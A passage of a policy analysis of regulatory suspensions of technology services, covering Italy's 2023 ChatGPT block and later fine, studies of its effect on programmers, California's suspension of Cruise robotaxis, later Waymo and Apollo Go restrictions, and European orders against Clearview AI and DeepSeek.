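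The information campaign went badly. On 15 May the newspaper *La Repubblica* published an interview with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and OpenAI bought space in two newspapers. The Garante objected strongly that OpenAI had not agreed the content with it in advance, and found OpenAI's later proposals for radio and television inadequate too. OpenAI said that it had no marketing department and had misunderstood what the Garante wanted. Threatening to suspend ChatGPT again would have been a drastic response to a poor publicity campaign. The Garante instead fined OpenAI for the failure a year and a half later.

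### Why Italy could act alone

Under Article 55 of the GDPR, each national authority by default enforces the law on its own territory. A company that serves Europeans from outside the EU must therefore answer to each authority separately.

Article 56 changes this for a company with an establishment in the EU, meaning a real and lasting operation there, such as a subsidiary. If the company's processing affects people in several countries, the authority in the country of its main or only establishment leads the case and consults the others. Lawyers call this the one-stop shop. It spares companies dozens of parallel investigations and reduces the risk of contradictory decisions. It also lets a company choose its main regulator by choosing where to open its European office.

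OpenAI had no establishment in the EU in March 2023, so the Garante could suspend ChatGPT without anyone's agreement. Any other national authority could have done the same, but only Italy's did. Several others opened investigations, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, set up a task force on ChatGPT. The Garante later issued a similar order against the two Chinese companies that run the chatbot DeepSeek (Garante, 2026).

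OpenAI argued that the GDPR did not apply when it released ChatGPT as a research preview on 30 November 2022, but only once Europeans discovered it and used it as a service. The Garante replied that the law applied from the first day, because OpenAI had decided to offer a service by putting a free, easy-to-use chatbot online for the whole world. This seems right, since a company could otherwise postpone its obligations by saying that it had not expected to be popular.

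OpenAI reported the breach to the Irish data protection authority on 23 March 2023 and created a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland, the next day. This was six days before the Italian order, so the order cannot have been the reason for creating it. On 15 February 2024 the Irish authority formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment and became its lead regulator.

Ireland was a conventional choice, since many American technology companies have their European headquarters there, drawn by its taxes, language and workforce. Critics have long accused Ireland's data protection authority of being too lenient with them, although in 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest GDPR fine up to that time.

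Italy keeps some power to suspend a service even when the lead regulator is in another country. Article 66 lets any authority concerned take provisional measures on its own territory, for up to three months, if people's rights need urgent protection. The 2023 suspension lasted about a month, so the Garante could probably still impose a similar one in a real emergency, but it would have to leave the full investigation and any fine to Ireland.

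### The €15 million fine and the Rome judgment

The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT returned. On 26 January 2024, it formally accused OpenAI of breaking the GDPR, 20 days before the Irish authority became the lead authority. It adopted its final decision on 2 November and announced it on 20 December.

The fine was €15 million, about 1.6% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023. The Garante set it in three parts:

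- €9 million for failing to identify a legal basis for training before ChatGPT's launch, for poor information and for the lack of age checks;
- €5.68 million for the failed information campaign;
- €320,000 for not reporting the breach of 20 March to the Garante.

More than a third of the fine was for violating one of the conditions for ChatGPT's return. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign.

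Because Ireland was the lead regulator by then, the Garante had to explain why it could still decide the case. It argued that Italy kept jurisdiction over violations completed before 15 February 2024, while ongoing ones passed to Ireland. For example, OpenAI had missed the 23 March 2023 deadline for reporting the data breach, so that violation was already complete. ChatGPT was still producing false information about people, so the Garante referred that part of the case to Ireland. It also referred the question of whether legitimate interest could justify the training.

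OpenAI challenged the fine on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court in Rome suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the Garante's whole decision. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) accepted OpenAI's first ground, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case, and did not rule on the other nine.

The judge, Damiana Colla, relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board. According to the opinion, if a company creates its main or only EU establishment before a final decision in a case against it, the case moves to the authority in the country where that establishment is. The Garante had started its proceedings lawfully in January 2024 but should have handed them over in February.

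The Garante replied that the opinion covered only continuing breaches. Colla rejected this because the opinion describes its subject as "mainly" such breaches, which implies that it covers others too. She also objected that an authority must examine the facts to know whether a breach is complete or continuing, but must first know whether it has jurisdiction. Sorting breaches this way could also split one dispute between two authorities, as had happened here. Other national authorities with open investigations into ChatGPT had sent their files to Ireland.

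The court's rule is clearer and easier to apply than the Garante's, but it lets a company under investigation change its regulator by opening an office before the decision arrives. The board's opinion offers some protection by requiring an establishment to be a lasting operation, not just a letterbox. Still, a large company that intends to do business in Europe can easily meet that test and choose where and when to do so.

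PPC Land's trade press article *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* presented the case as an abuse of the system. It drew on an analysis by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who stressed that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The dates do not show that OpenAI opened its Irish office to escape Italian jurisdiction. The company said it had been working on the office before the breach, and it had ordinary business reasons to want one. The court's test does not depend on motive, so the move worked regardless of its purpose.

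OpenAI had not asked the court to review the suspension of March 2023, so the judgment does not affect that order. It also does not settle whether OpenAI had a legal basis for its training. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the Garante had removed the fining decision from its own website after the court suspended it. The emergency order produced nearly all of the practical results within a month, before any court was involved. The full procedure took another three years and led to a fine that OpenAI did not have to pay.

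### What happened to programmers' work

The ban was sudden and covered a single country, which made it useful to economists. Three studies of programmers compare the change in activity in Italy with the change in similar countries over the same days, a method called difference-in-differences. The method assumes that without the ban, activity in Italy would have changed as it did in those countries. The studies use data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code and that records the time of every action.

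Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, published their results before the ban ended. They followed more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Their preferred measure was the release, a version of a program ready for others to download. Among users who listed an employer or another organisation, the chance of making a release on a given day was about 2.4%. In the first two working days of the ban, it dropped by 1.2 percentage points, or about 50%, in Italy relative to the other countries. They found no significant difference over the next three working days.

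The evidence for this 50% fall is weak. Releases are so rare that the margin of error runs from a fall of about 10% to one of about 90%. The paper tested four measures of activity on two groups of users, and only one of the eight results for those two days was statistically significant. Total activity and code contributions did not change detectably, and users without a listed organisation showed no effect.

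The same paper looked for signs of circumvention. It tracked Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and the number of people using Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. It compared Italy with a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted mix of other EU countries that had followed the same trend before the ban. Both measures rose significantly. They do not show how many Italians got round the block, however, because people may search for a VPN without using one to reach ChatGPT, and they use Tor for many other purposes.

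A year later, the same two economists replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a different conclusion. It covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. The economists compared the last Monday to Thursday in March with the same weekdays in the first week of the ban, and now measured whether a user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day. Experienced programmers showed no overall change, apart from a small decline in routine tasks such as fixing bugs. Less experienced ones became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, though this effect then shrank. The quality of their work also improved.

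They attribute this to ChatGPT wasting beginners' time, citing a study in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. An experienced programmer might quickly discard a bad answer that a beginner would spend an afternoon trying to make work. This explanation is plausible for the ChatGPT of early 2023, but the GitHub data cannot confirm it because the data do not show who was using ChatGPT or for what.

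Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found nearly the opposite. They studied 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. They measured productivity by counting new projects, saved changes to code and proposals to add code to a project, and found that losing ChatGPT reduced it by 6.4%. Programmers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT came back, reviews, discussions and reports of problems rose by 9.6%. ChatGPT increased beginners' productivity the most, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found that beginners did better without it.

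### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they cover different lengths of time. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few, since programmers work in cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. In the first days of a ban, a beginner might publish nearly finished work or make many small attempts at a problem, and slow down only later. A longer period captures more of these changes, but it also includes more public holidays and other events that differ between countries and are unrelated to ChatGPT.

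The studies also used different measures. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether someone did anything productive on a given day, so one small correction counted as much as twenty large ones. Bonabi and colleagues added up the actions. The number of beginners active on a given day could therefore rise while the total amount of work falls. Neither measure reflects the value of the code, and a programmer who pastes in ChatGPT's suggestions may save many changes without achieving much.

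All the estimates are averages over people who used ChatGPT and people who had never tried it. If a quarter of Italian programmers had been using it, for instance, their productivity would have had to fall by about 26% to produce an average fall of 6.4%. That is large but not absurd, since Bonabi and colleagues cite a field experiment in which programmers completed about 26% more tasks with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type. Copilot stayed available in Italy throughout the ban, and some people used VPNs to reach ChatGPT. Both should have softened the loss, but Bonabi and colleagues tested for them and concluded that they made little difference.

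The longer study probably gives the better estimate of how a month without ChatGPT affected the amount of code people wrote. I would not put much weight on the exact figure, or on either account of beginners, until someone can link the GitHub records to ChatGPT use.

### Share prices and financial analysts

In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI had about 9% lower stock returns during the ban than less exposed companies. They also found that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts, which suggests that some had been using ChatGPT to read and summarise company information.

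The finding about analysts is easier to believe than the 9% estimate. ChatGPT was four months old, and few companies can have depended on it so heavily that losing it for a month would reduce their value by that much. If the estimate is right, investors were probably reacting to something larger, such as the prospect that Italy would restrict AI for years. The estimate may also reflect other events that affected the same companies. For example, banks and insurers do a lot of work that AI could affect, and their shares were unsettled that spring after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank and the rescue of Credit Suisse.

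### How far the results apply to later bans

The studies measure the effects of losing a tool that most of its users had only just begun to use. Programmers still remembered how they had worked in November 2022 and could go back to it. Few companies had built ChatGPT into their products or daily operations. A similar ban today would interrupt far more work, including tasks that AI agents carry out with little human help, so the 2023 findings are a poor guide to its effects.

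Users who lost ChatGPT today, however, could switch to one of several comparable chatbots within minutes, which was harder in 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Claude and Google's Bard among the alternatives that Italians could still use during the ban, but both were only weeks old, and Google did not open Bard to users in the EU until July 2023. An order against a single company would therefore disrupt users less today than the 2023 ban might suggest, while an order covering all the leading models would disrupt them much more.

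The ban was also short, and after 11 April Italians knew that ChatGPT might return by the end of the month. People who expect a tool back soon can postpone some work and put up with the inconvenience. They have little reason to pay for a replacement, retrain staff or move a business abroad, as they might if the ban were indefinite.

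## California's suspension of Cruise robotaxis in 2023

On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the permits that let Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors, run driverless taxis. Three weeks earlier, one of Cruise's cars had dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and Cruise had not mentioned the dragging when it briefed the DMV the next day. Cruise had needed permission before its first ride, unlike OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT in Italy, so the DMV could stop the service by withdrawing that permission, which Cruise never regained.

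### California's two permits

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two agencies. The DMV decides whether its cars may use public roads, and issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the cars for public use. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates limousines and ride-hailing, then decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. For example, in November 2025 the DMV enlarged the area open to Waymo, Cruise's main rival, but CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that Waymo still needed the CPUC's approval to start in San Diego.

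The DMV could suspend a deployment permit in two ways under the rules in force in 2023, set out in the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*. For paperwork failures, such as inadequate insurance or misleading statements in the application, it had to give 30 days' notice. It could suspend immediately if, among other things:

- the company had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology;
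- the cars were subject to an open federal recall of their self-driving system;
- the DMV judged from the cars' performance that they were not safe for the public.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) can suspend a carrier's permit if the carrier breaks state law, the terms of the permit or the commission's rules. The CPUC's driverless permits depend on the DMV's permits, so a DMV suspension also stops the paid rides.

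### The crash and the briefings

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a junction in downtown San Francisco against a red light when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. The Nissan's driver fled.

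The fullest account of what Cruise did next is a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired. Cruise filed the report with the CPUC in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. They found that a Cruise engineer had described the second movement in a company chat channel at 3:45 am on 3 October, and that more than 100 employees knew of the dragging before the day's briefings began.

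| Agency | What happened on 3 October | When it received or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator | Cruise played a video over a poor connection and did not mention the dragging | Within hours |
| DMV | The same | 13 October |
| CPUC | A Cruise employee telephoned and did not mention the dragging | 19 October |
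| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | Cruise played the full video several times without trouble | In the meeting |

Cruise planned to play the video and wait for questions. This worked only with the city departments, when a fire official asked whether the car had moved again with the woman underneath and Cruise confirmed that it had.

The DMV maintains that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the full 45 seconds, or tried to, but a forensic review could not establish which video the DMV had seen. Some officials may also have looked away in shock. A Cruise employee remembered offering to show the video to a CPUC analyst he had telephoned, but the analyst denied that any offer was made, in a sworn statement filed by the California Public Utilities Commission (2023).

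These disputes are less important than they seem, because Cruise could have told the regulators what had happened. Its executives were preoccupied with early news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. They gave journalists a video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian, and did not correct the story after they learned more.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. It also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging. The firm was investigating its own clients. The legal scholar Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted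 a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that poor judgement and an unreliable internet connection were to blame.

### The suspension order

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) rests on two of the grounds for immediate action. The DMV found that the cars were unsafe, because the attempt to pull over had put the woman at risk of further injury. It also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by leaving out that movement. Cruise had to stop all commercial driverless operations until it showed that it had corrected both problems. Cruise had five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV would then have to hold within 21 days, but the suspension would continue in the meantime.

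*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) announced that the California DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless testing permit as well. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so it could work on a repair. There was "no set time" for the suspension to end. The DMV also sent Cruise a list of what it had to supply to get the permits back, including a root-cause analysis of the crash, evidence that it had tested its changes, and a detailed explanation of why it had not shared the complete video at first.

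### Why the order took effect at once

Cruise had learned of the likely suspension the evening before, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the director of the DMV to plead for another solution. Once the order arrived, Cruise had little choice but to comply, because driving without a permit is illegal whether or not anyone has proved the car dangerous. To return, Cruise had to show that it deserved to. The Garante, by contrast, had to work out what was wrong with a service already in use and write conditions for it.

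The cars were also easy to find because they had no drivers and carried sensors on their roofs. The order included a reminder that police could impound any that operated during the suspension. Cruise's headquarters, staff and vehicles were in San Francisco, within reach of a Californian court.

Passengers in San Francisco could not get around the suspension, whereas people in Italy could still use ChatGPT through a VPN while it was blocked there. Passengers could switch to another company, and the DMV did not object to that because its complaint was about Cruise's software and lack of candour.

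The suspension removed one operator but left the technology in use. Waymo kept its permits and continued to carry passengers in San Francisco, where it could also take Cruise's customers. In August 2023, the CPUC had allowed both companies to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. On the day of the suspension, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) repeated the San Francisco City Attorney's call for the commission to reverse that expansion for both companies, but the commission did not. By November 2025, Waymo was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles, according to CBS News.

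### The nationwide halt and the end of Cruise

The DMV's order covered only California, but within days Cruise stopped driverless operations in every city, saying it wanted to rebuild public trust. On 2 November it filed a recall of the software in 950 cars. It had written an update that would have kept the car still in the 2 October crash, and promised to install it before any driverless car returned to the road. Vogt resigned in November, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce in December.

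The fines were small compared with GM's investment in Cruise. Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle, but the commission imposed $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise had withheld information. Claims Journal (2024) describes this as the maximum. In September 2024, NHTSA added a $1.5 million civil penalty for incomplete crash reports, and Cruise's agreement with federal prosecutors included a $500,000 criminal fine. The three fines total about $2.1 million, and GM had by then put more than $10 billion into Cruise.

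Losing the permits harmed Cruise far more than the fines did. Cruise repaired the software within weeks, but the CPUC kept the company's passenger permit suspended too, and in June 2024 NBC Bay Area reported there was still no date for its return. Cruise resumed some driving that year with people behind the wheel. On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business.

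The suspension probably hastened GM's decision to stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, since Cruise had lost more than a year of driverless service while Waymo expanded. It was not the only cause, because Cruise was already losing large sums before the crash and GM could have continued to fund it. The DMV never banned Cruise, but GM ended the funding before Cruise got its permits back.

### Whether the DMV punished concealment or danger

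The timing suggests that concealment mattered more. The DMV had the full video on 13 October but did not suspend Cruise until 11 days later. After a meeting on 16 October, a Cruise employee wrote that a DMV official wanted to close the incident before moving on to Cruise's plans for a larger fleet. On 23 October, a political consultant told Cruise that the department was furious because it believed it had not seen the whole video. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning, it might well have kept its permits and faced a recall and some limits on its fleet. That August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV had only asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

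The same software was in 950 cars, and any of them might have dragged someone in similar circumstances. The recall would have given the DMV a separate ground for immediate suspension, even without proof that Cruise had hidden anything. Concealment is also a safety problem, because the DMV depends on the company for nearly all its evidence and has little reason to trust its figures on other crashes if it cannot trust its account of one.

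Cruise said that this was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving, but one injury is too few to show whether its cars injured pedestrians more or less often than human drivers do. If such injuries happen at random, one in five million miles is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. American drivers as a whole injure a pedestrian roughly once in 50 million miles, which falls within that range, and the rate on crowded city streets is higher.

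Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death, so Cruise would have needed to drive around 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars had a lower death rate than human drivers. Minor crashes happen often enough to compare, and Cruise had published comparisons that favoured its cars over human ride-hailing drivers. However, robotaxi companies must report scrapes that human drivers often do not, and a low rate of scrapes is little evidence of how often rare, severe failures occur.

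The data could not show whether Cruise's cars were more or less dangerous than human drivers, but the DMV did not have to show this. It found that the car could not detect that a person was underneath it, a specific failure that a single video could prove. If the DMV had needed to wait for a reliable accident rate, it would have had to leave cars with this defect on the road for years.

### Later robotaxi suspensions

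California has since adopted rules that let its DMV restrict a permit where full suspension is unnecessary. They were approved on 28 April 2026, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). Under the text it adopted, the DMV can reduce the number of cars, limit the areas, road types, weather or hours in which they operate, or require a person in each car again. It can do so immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard".

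On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May after similar incidents and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles, then resumed the rides in late July. Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that from 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state until the company shows that they can detect and respond to such situations. The public learned of the order six days later.

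Waymo's cars stayed on ordinary streets, where they make more than half a million trips a week. The DMV could restrict only the dangerous use because a car's software can detect which road it is on. Like Cruise, Waymo went further than the order required and paused freeway rides in all its markets. Both companies used much the same software everywhere, and a crash in Phoenix after a warning in California would have been very hard to defend. The second round of incidents also shows the weakness of lifting a suspension on the basis of a repair, because the company and the regulator may both believe the repair works and find out otherwise only when the cars return to real traffic.

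In Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, some 80 to 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service lost contact with its servers and stopped where they were, many of them on ring roads. Other vehicles ran into some of them, and passengers were stranded on an elevated road for nearly two hours, according to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网). Police reported no injuries. Apollo Go confirmed the next day that it had suspended service across the city, and 100 days later most of the cars were still parked under covers.

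*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that the Chinese authorities also suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months and restored them in July. California's suspension of Cruise alone was fairer to competitors, but it suited a fault in one company's software. Any operator can lose its connection, and a draft national standard completed in June reflects this by requiring every automated driving system to cope on its own when communications fail.

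## Orders against companies abroad: Clearview AI and DeepSeek

OpenAI and Cruise obeyed the orders against them. OpenAI wanted to return to Italy, and Cruise's cars were in California, where the police could impound them. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, appears to have no office or assets in the EU and has mostly ignored the European authorities that told it to stop. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek had no European branch either, but it wanted users abroad, which gave some authorities more leverage.

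### The orders against Clearview AI

Clearview's software crawls the public web for photographs of faces and converts each face into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. When a police officer uploads a picture of a suspect, the software finds photographs with similar vectors and returns them with links to where they appeared. The database held more than 60 billion images by May 2025, according to Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*. Clearview sells mainly to police and security agencies, although the Austrian privacy group noyb notes that Walmart and Bank of America have also used the software.

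Clearview did not ask the people in the photographs for their consent. EU law generally forbids using biometric data to identify people, with a few exceptions such as explicit consent. Several European authorities found that Clearview had no legal basis for its database.

| Authority | What Clearview had to do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, 2021 | Delete one complainant's biometric data | None |
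| Italy, 2022 | Delete Italians' data and appoint a representative in the EU | €20 million |
| Britain, May 2022 | Stop collecting British residents' data and delete what it held | £7.5 million |
| Greece, July 2022 | Stop processing and delete the data of people in Greece | €20 million |
| France, October 2022 | Stop collecting data without a legal basis and delete the data of people in France | €20 million, then €5.2 million |
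| Austria, 2023 | Delete one complainant's data and appoint a representative in the EU | None |
| Netherlands, May 2024 | End four violations, which in effect meant ceasing its current operations in the EU | €30.5 million |

France imposed its second penalty on Clearview because the company had two months to prove that it had complied and sent nothing, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Facial recognition* (2023). The Library of Congress's *Netherlands* (2024) reports that the Dutch authority found Clearview had knowingly carried on after other countries punished it, and the authority treated this as a sign of intent.

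The penalties in the EU add up to €95.7 million. Clearview had not paid any of it by April 2025, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon and its Italian partner IrpiMedia. The company apparently had not deleted the data either.

### Why nobody could collect

The Greek authority had trouble delivering its decision. It sent the papers through the foreign ministry to the Greek consulate in New York, the city where Clearview has its legal address. According to an internal consular document from September 2024 that Solomon obtained, no Clearview representative had come to collect them. Italy tried the same route and got no reply. EU law requires a foreign company in Clearview's position to appoint a representative in the EU, partly to avoid this problem, but Clearview has never appointed one.

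Delivering the fine to Clearview would not be enough to collect it. No treaty obliges American courts to enforce European data protection fines, and many countries, including the United States, do not recognise foreign administrative penalties, according to a 2021 study for the European Data Protection Board. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports that Guido Scorza, then a member of the Garante's board, said in 2025 that he was working with the US Federal Trade Commission to notify Clearview formally, and that an American judge might then order the company to cooperate. Nobody seems to have obtained such an order.

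Some officials never expected to succeed. Solomon quotes a Greek official who called the fine a "strategy of name and shame". Public shaming may deter companies that could lose European customers, but Clearview sells mostly to American police forces and federal agencies, which have little reason to care about a Greek regulator's opinion of the company.

Clearview has made concessions when it faced courts that could enforce rulings against it. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit in Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data, by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide. It also agreed not to sell access to any Illinois state or local agency, including the police, for five years. The settlement did not require Clearview to delete the whole database, so even in a US court it agreed to less than the European authorities had ordered.

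European authorities have had more success acting against Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using the software. A police force cannot ignore a regulator in its own country. The Dutch authority has also warned Dutch organisations that they risk heavy fines if they use Clearview.

Clearview's one visible concession came after the Italian decision, when it blocked trial access from European IP addresses, according to Biometric Update. By 2025 its tool seemed to be reachable from the EU only through a VPN. The orders and warnings have therefore helped keep European organisations from searching the database, but they have done almost nothing to achieve their main purpose, which was to remove Europeans' data from it.

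Closing Clearview would not end the practice either. PimEyes offers face searches to the general public, and experts interviewed by Solomon believe it is registered in Belize. PimEyes denies that it processes biometric data and says it only compares images. IrpiMedia's reporters also found smaller services that take payment in cryptocurrency and hide who runs them.

### Whether European law applies to Clearview

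Clearview's main argument in the EU is that it has no premises or customers there and does nothing else that would bring it under EU law. The first two points may well be true, but the GDPR also covers a foreign company whose data processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU, whether or not those people are its customers.

The company also says that it couldn't comply even if it wanted to. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, argued that Clearview can't tell from a photograph whether someone is French, so it can't delete the data of French residents. This does make an order covering a whole country hard to carry out, though Clearview could use web addresses, languages and location data to estimate who lives there. It is a weak reason to ignore a request from an individual, because the software can easily find a person's pictures from a photograph they send in.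 Clearview would then have to keep some record of that face, or its crawler might collect the same pictures again.

Britain is the only European country where Clearview has contested its punishment in court, according to noyb. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so its rulings interpret nearly the same text. In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the Information Commissioner, decided that the Commissioner had no power over Clearview. The tribunal accepted that Clearview's work related to monitoring people in Britain, but held that the work fell outside the regulation because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies.

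Three judges reversed that decision on 6 October 2025. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) settled three points of interpretation:

- The exclusion for activities outside EU law covers only activities that member states have kept under their own control. A private company does not come within it by selling services to a foreign state.
- Monitoring does not require a person to watch anyone. Automatically collecting, sorting and storing data can count if someone may later use it to profile a person.
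- A company's processing can "relate to" monitoring even if its customers do the monitoring.

The Commissioner won only a partial victory on the first point, because the tribunal rejected both sides' readings of the exclusion, including the wider one the Commissioner had proposed. The tribunal decided only that the Commissioner had jurisdiction, and sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to rule on the fine and the deletion order.

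That has not happened yet, because the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal in December 2025. The Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026 and had apparently not ruled by early December. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, describes the grounds of appeal using a written argument by Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the Commissioner. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone or that its processing relates to its customers' monitoring, and says its work for foreign states is exempt in any case. Privacy International replies that the appeal must fail if Clearview itself does the monitoring, because Clearview does not claim immunity for its own activities.

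Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview also told the court a deletion order could end its business. If it really cannot separate British faces from the rest, one country's order might force it to delete data about people everywhere, much as Anthropic turned off two models for all its customers because it could not identify the foreign ones. Clearview helped create this difficulty by collecting billions of images of faces without recording where the people lived, so it would be odd to let that protect it.

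The judgment will matter to other foreign companies that collect data about people in Britain. It may do little for the people in Clearview's database, because the Commissioner could win every remaining stage of the case and still have no way to collect the £7.5 million fine in New York.

### The criminal complaint in Austria

On 28 October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties, and section 63 of Austria's data protection act punishes certain deliberate misuses of personal data with up to a year in prison. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) noted that the executives could face jail.

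A fine against Clearview can't be collected without European assets to seize, but criminal charges could reach its managers if they travel to Europe. Criminal law also gives prosecutors procedures for working together across the EU that data protection authorities lack. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, said that countries already run cross-border criminal cases over stolen bicycles.

A complaint is only a request to investigate, and the prosecutors do not appear to have announced any charges since. They would have to prove intent by named individuals, which is harder than showing that a company broke a rule. Executives who stay in the United States would probably be safe, because the US government is unlikely to extradite Americans for supplying a tool that its own immigration service uses. The Dutch authority has also been looking into directors' personal liability, but has said little about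 it publicly.

### Italy and South Korea respond to DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot became one of the most downloaded apps in the world in January 2025, after the company released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower reported cost. The chatbot sent users' conversations to servers in China.

On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot for information about the service, according to the data protection blog datenschutz notizen. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante called this reply completely insufficient and announced an immediate block and an investigation in a press release, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

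The Garante used the same GDPR power against DeepSeek as it had against ChatGPT. The ChatGPT order was temporary, but the *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) imposed a "definitive" limitation and set no conditions for DeepSeek's return. This order is therefore closer to a prohibition than a suspension, although the Garante left itself free to decide otherwise after its investigation.

DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the order. The website and installed copies kept working, at least at first, because DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI, did not block Italian visitors. The Garante does not appear to have announced a final decision or any change by DeepSeek in response.

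DeepSeek was later willing to deal with a different Italian regulator. At the start of 2026, the competition authority announced that it had closed a separate case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can give false answers. Those warnings were much easier to provide than the changes needed to satisfy the Garante, which had objected to how the service handled its users' data.

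DeepSeek responded very differently to South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), which contacted it on 31 January. The company appointed a representative in the country and admitted that it had not properly considered Korean law. New downloads stopped on 15 February. Information Security Buzz reported that the website remained accessible, and people who had already installed the app could keep using it. A PIPC official quoted in ABS-CBN's *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent* said that DeepSeek had suspended downloads voluntarily, though news reports often called the suspension a ban.

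The PIPC published its findings in April. DeepSeek had been sending users' prompts, along with information about their devices and networks, to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it did this to improve security and the design of the service. The PIPC replied that these purposes did not require entire prompts, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts on 10 April.

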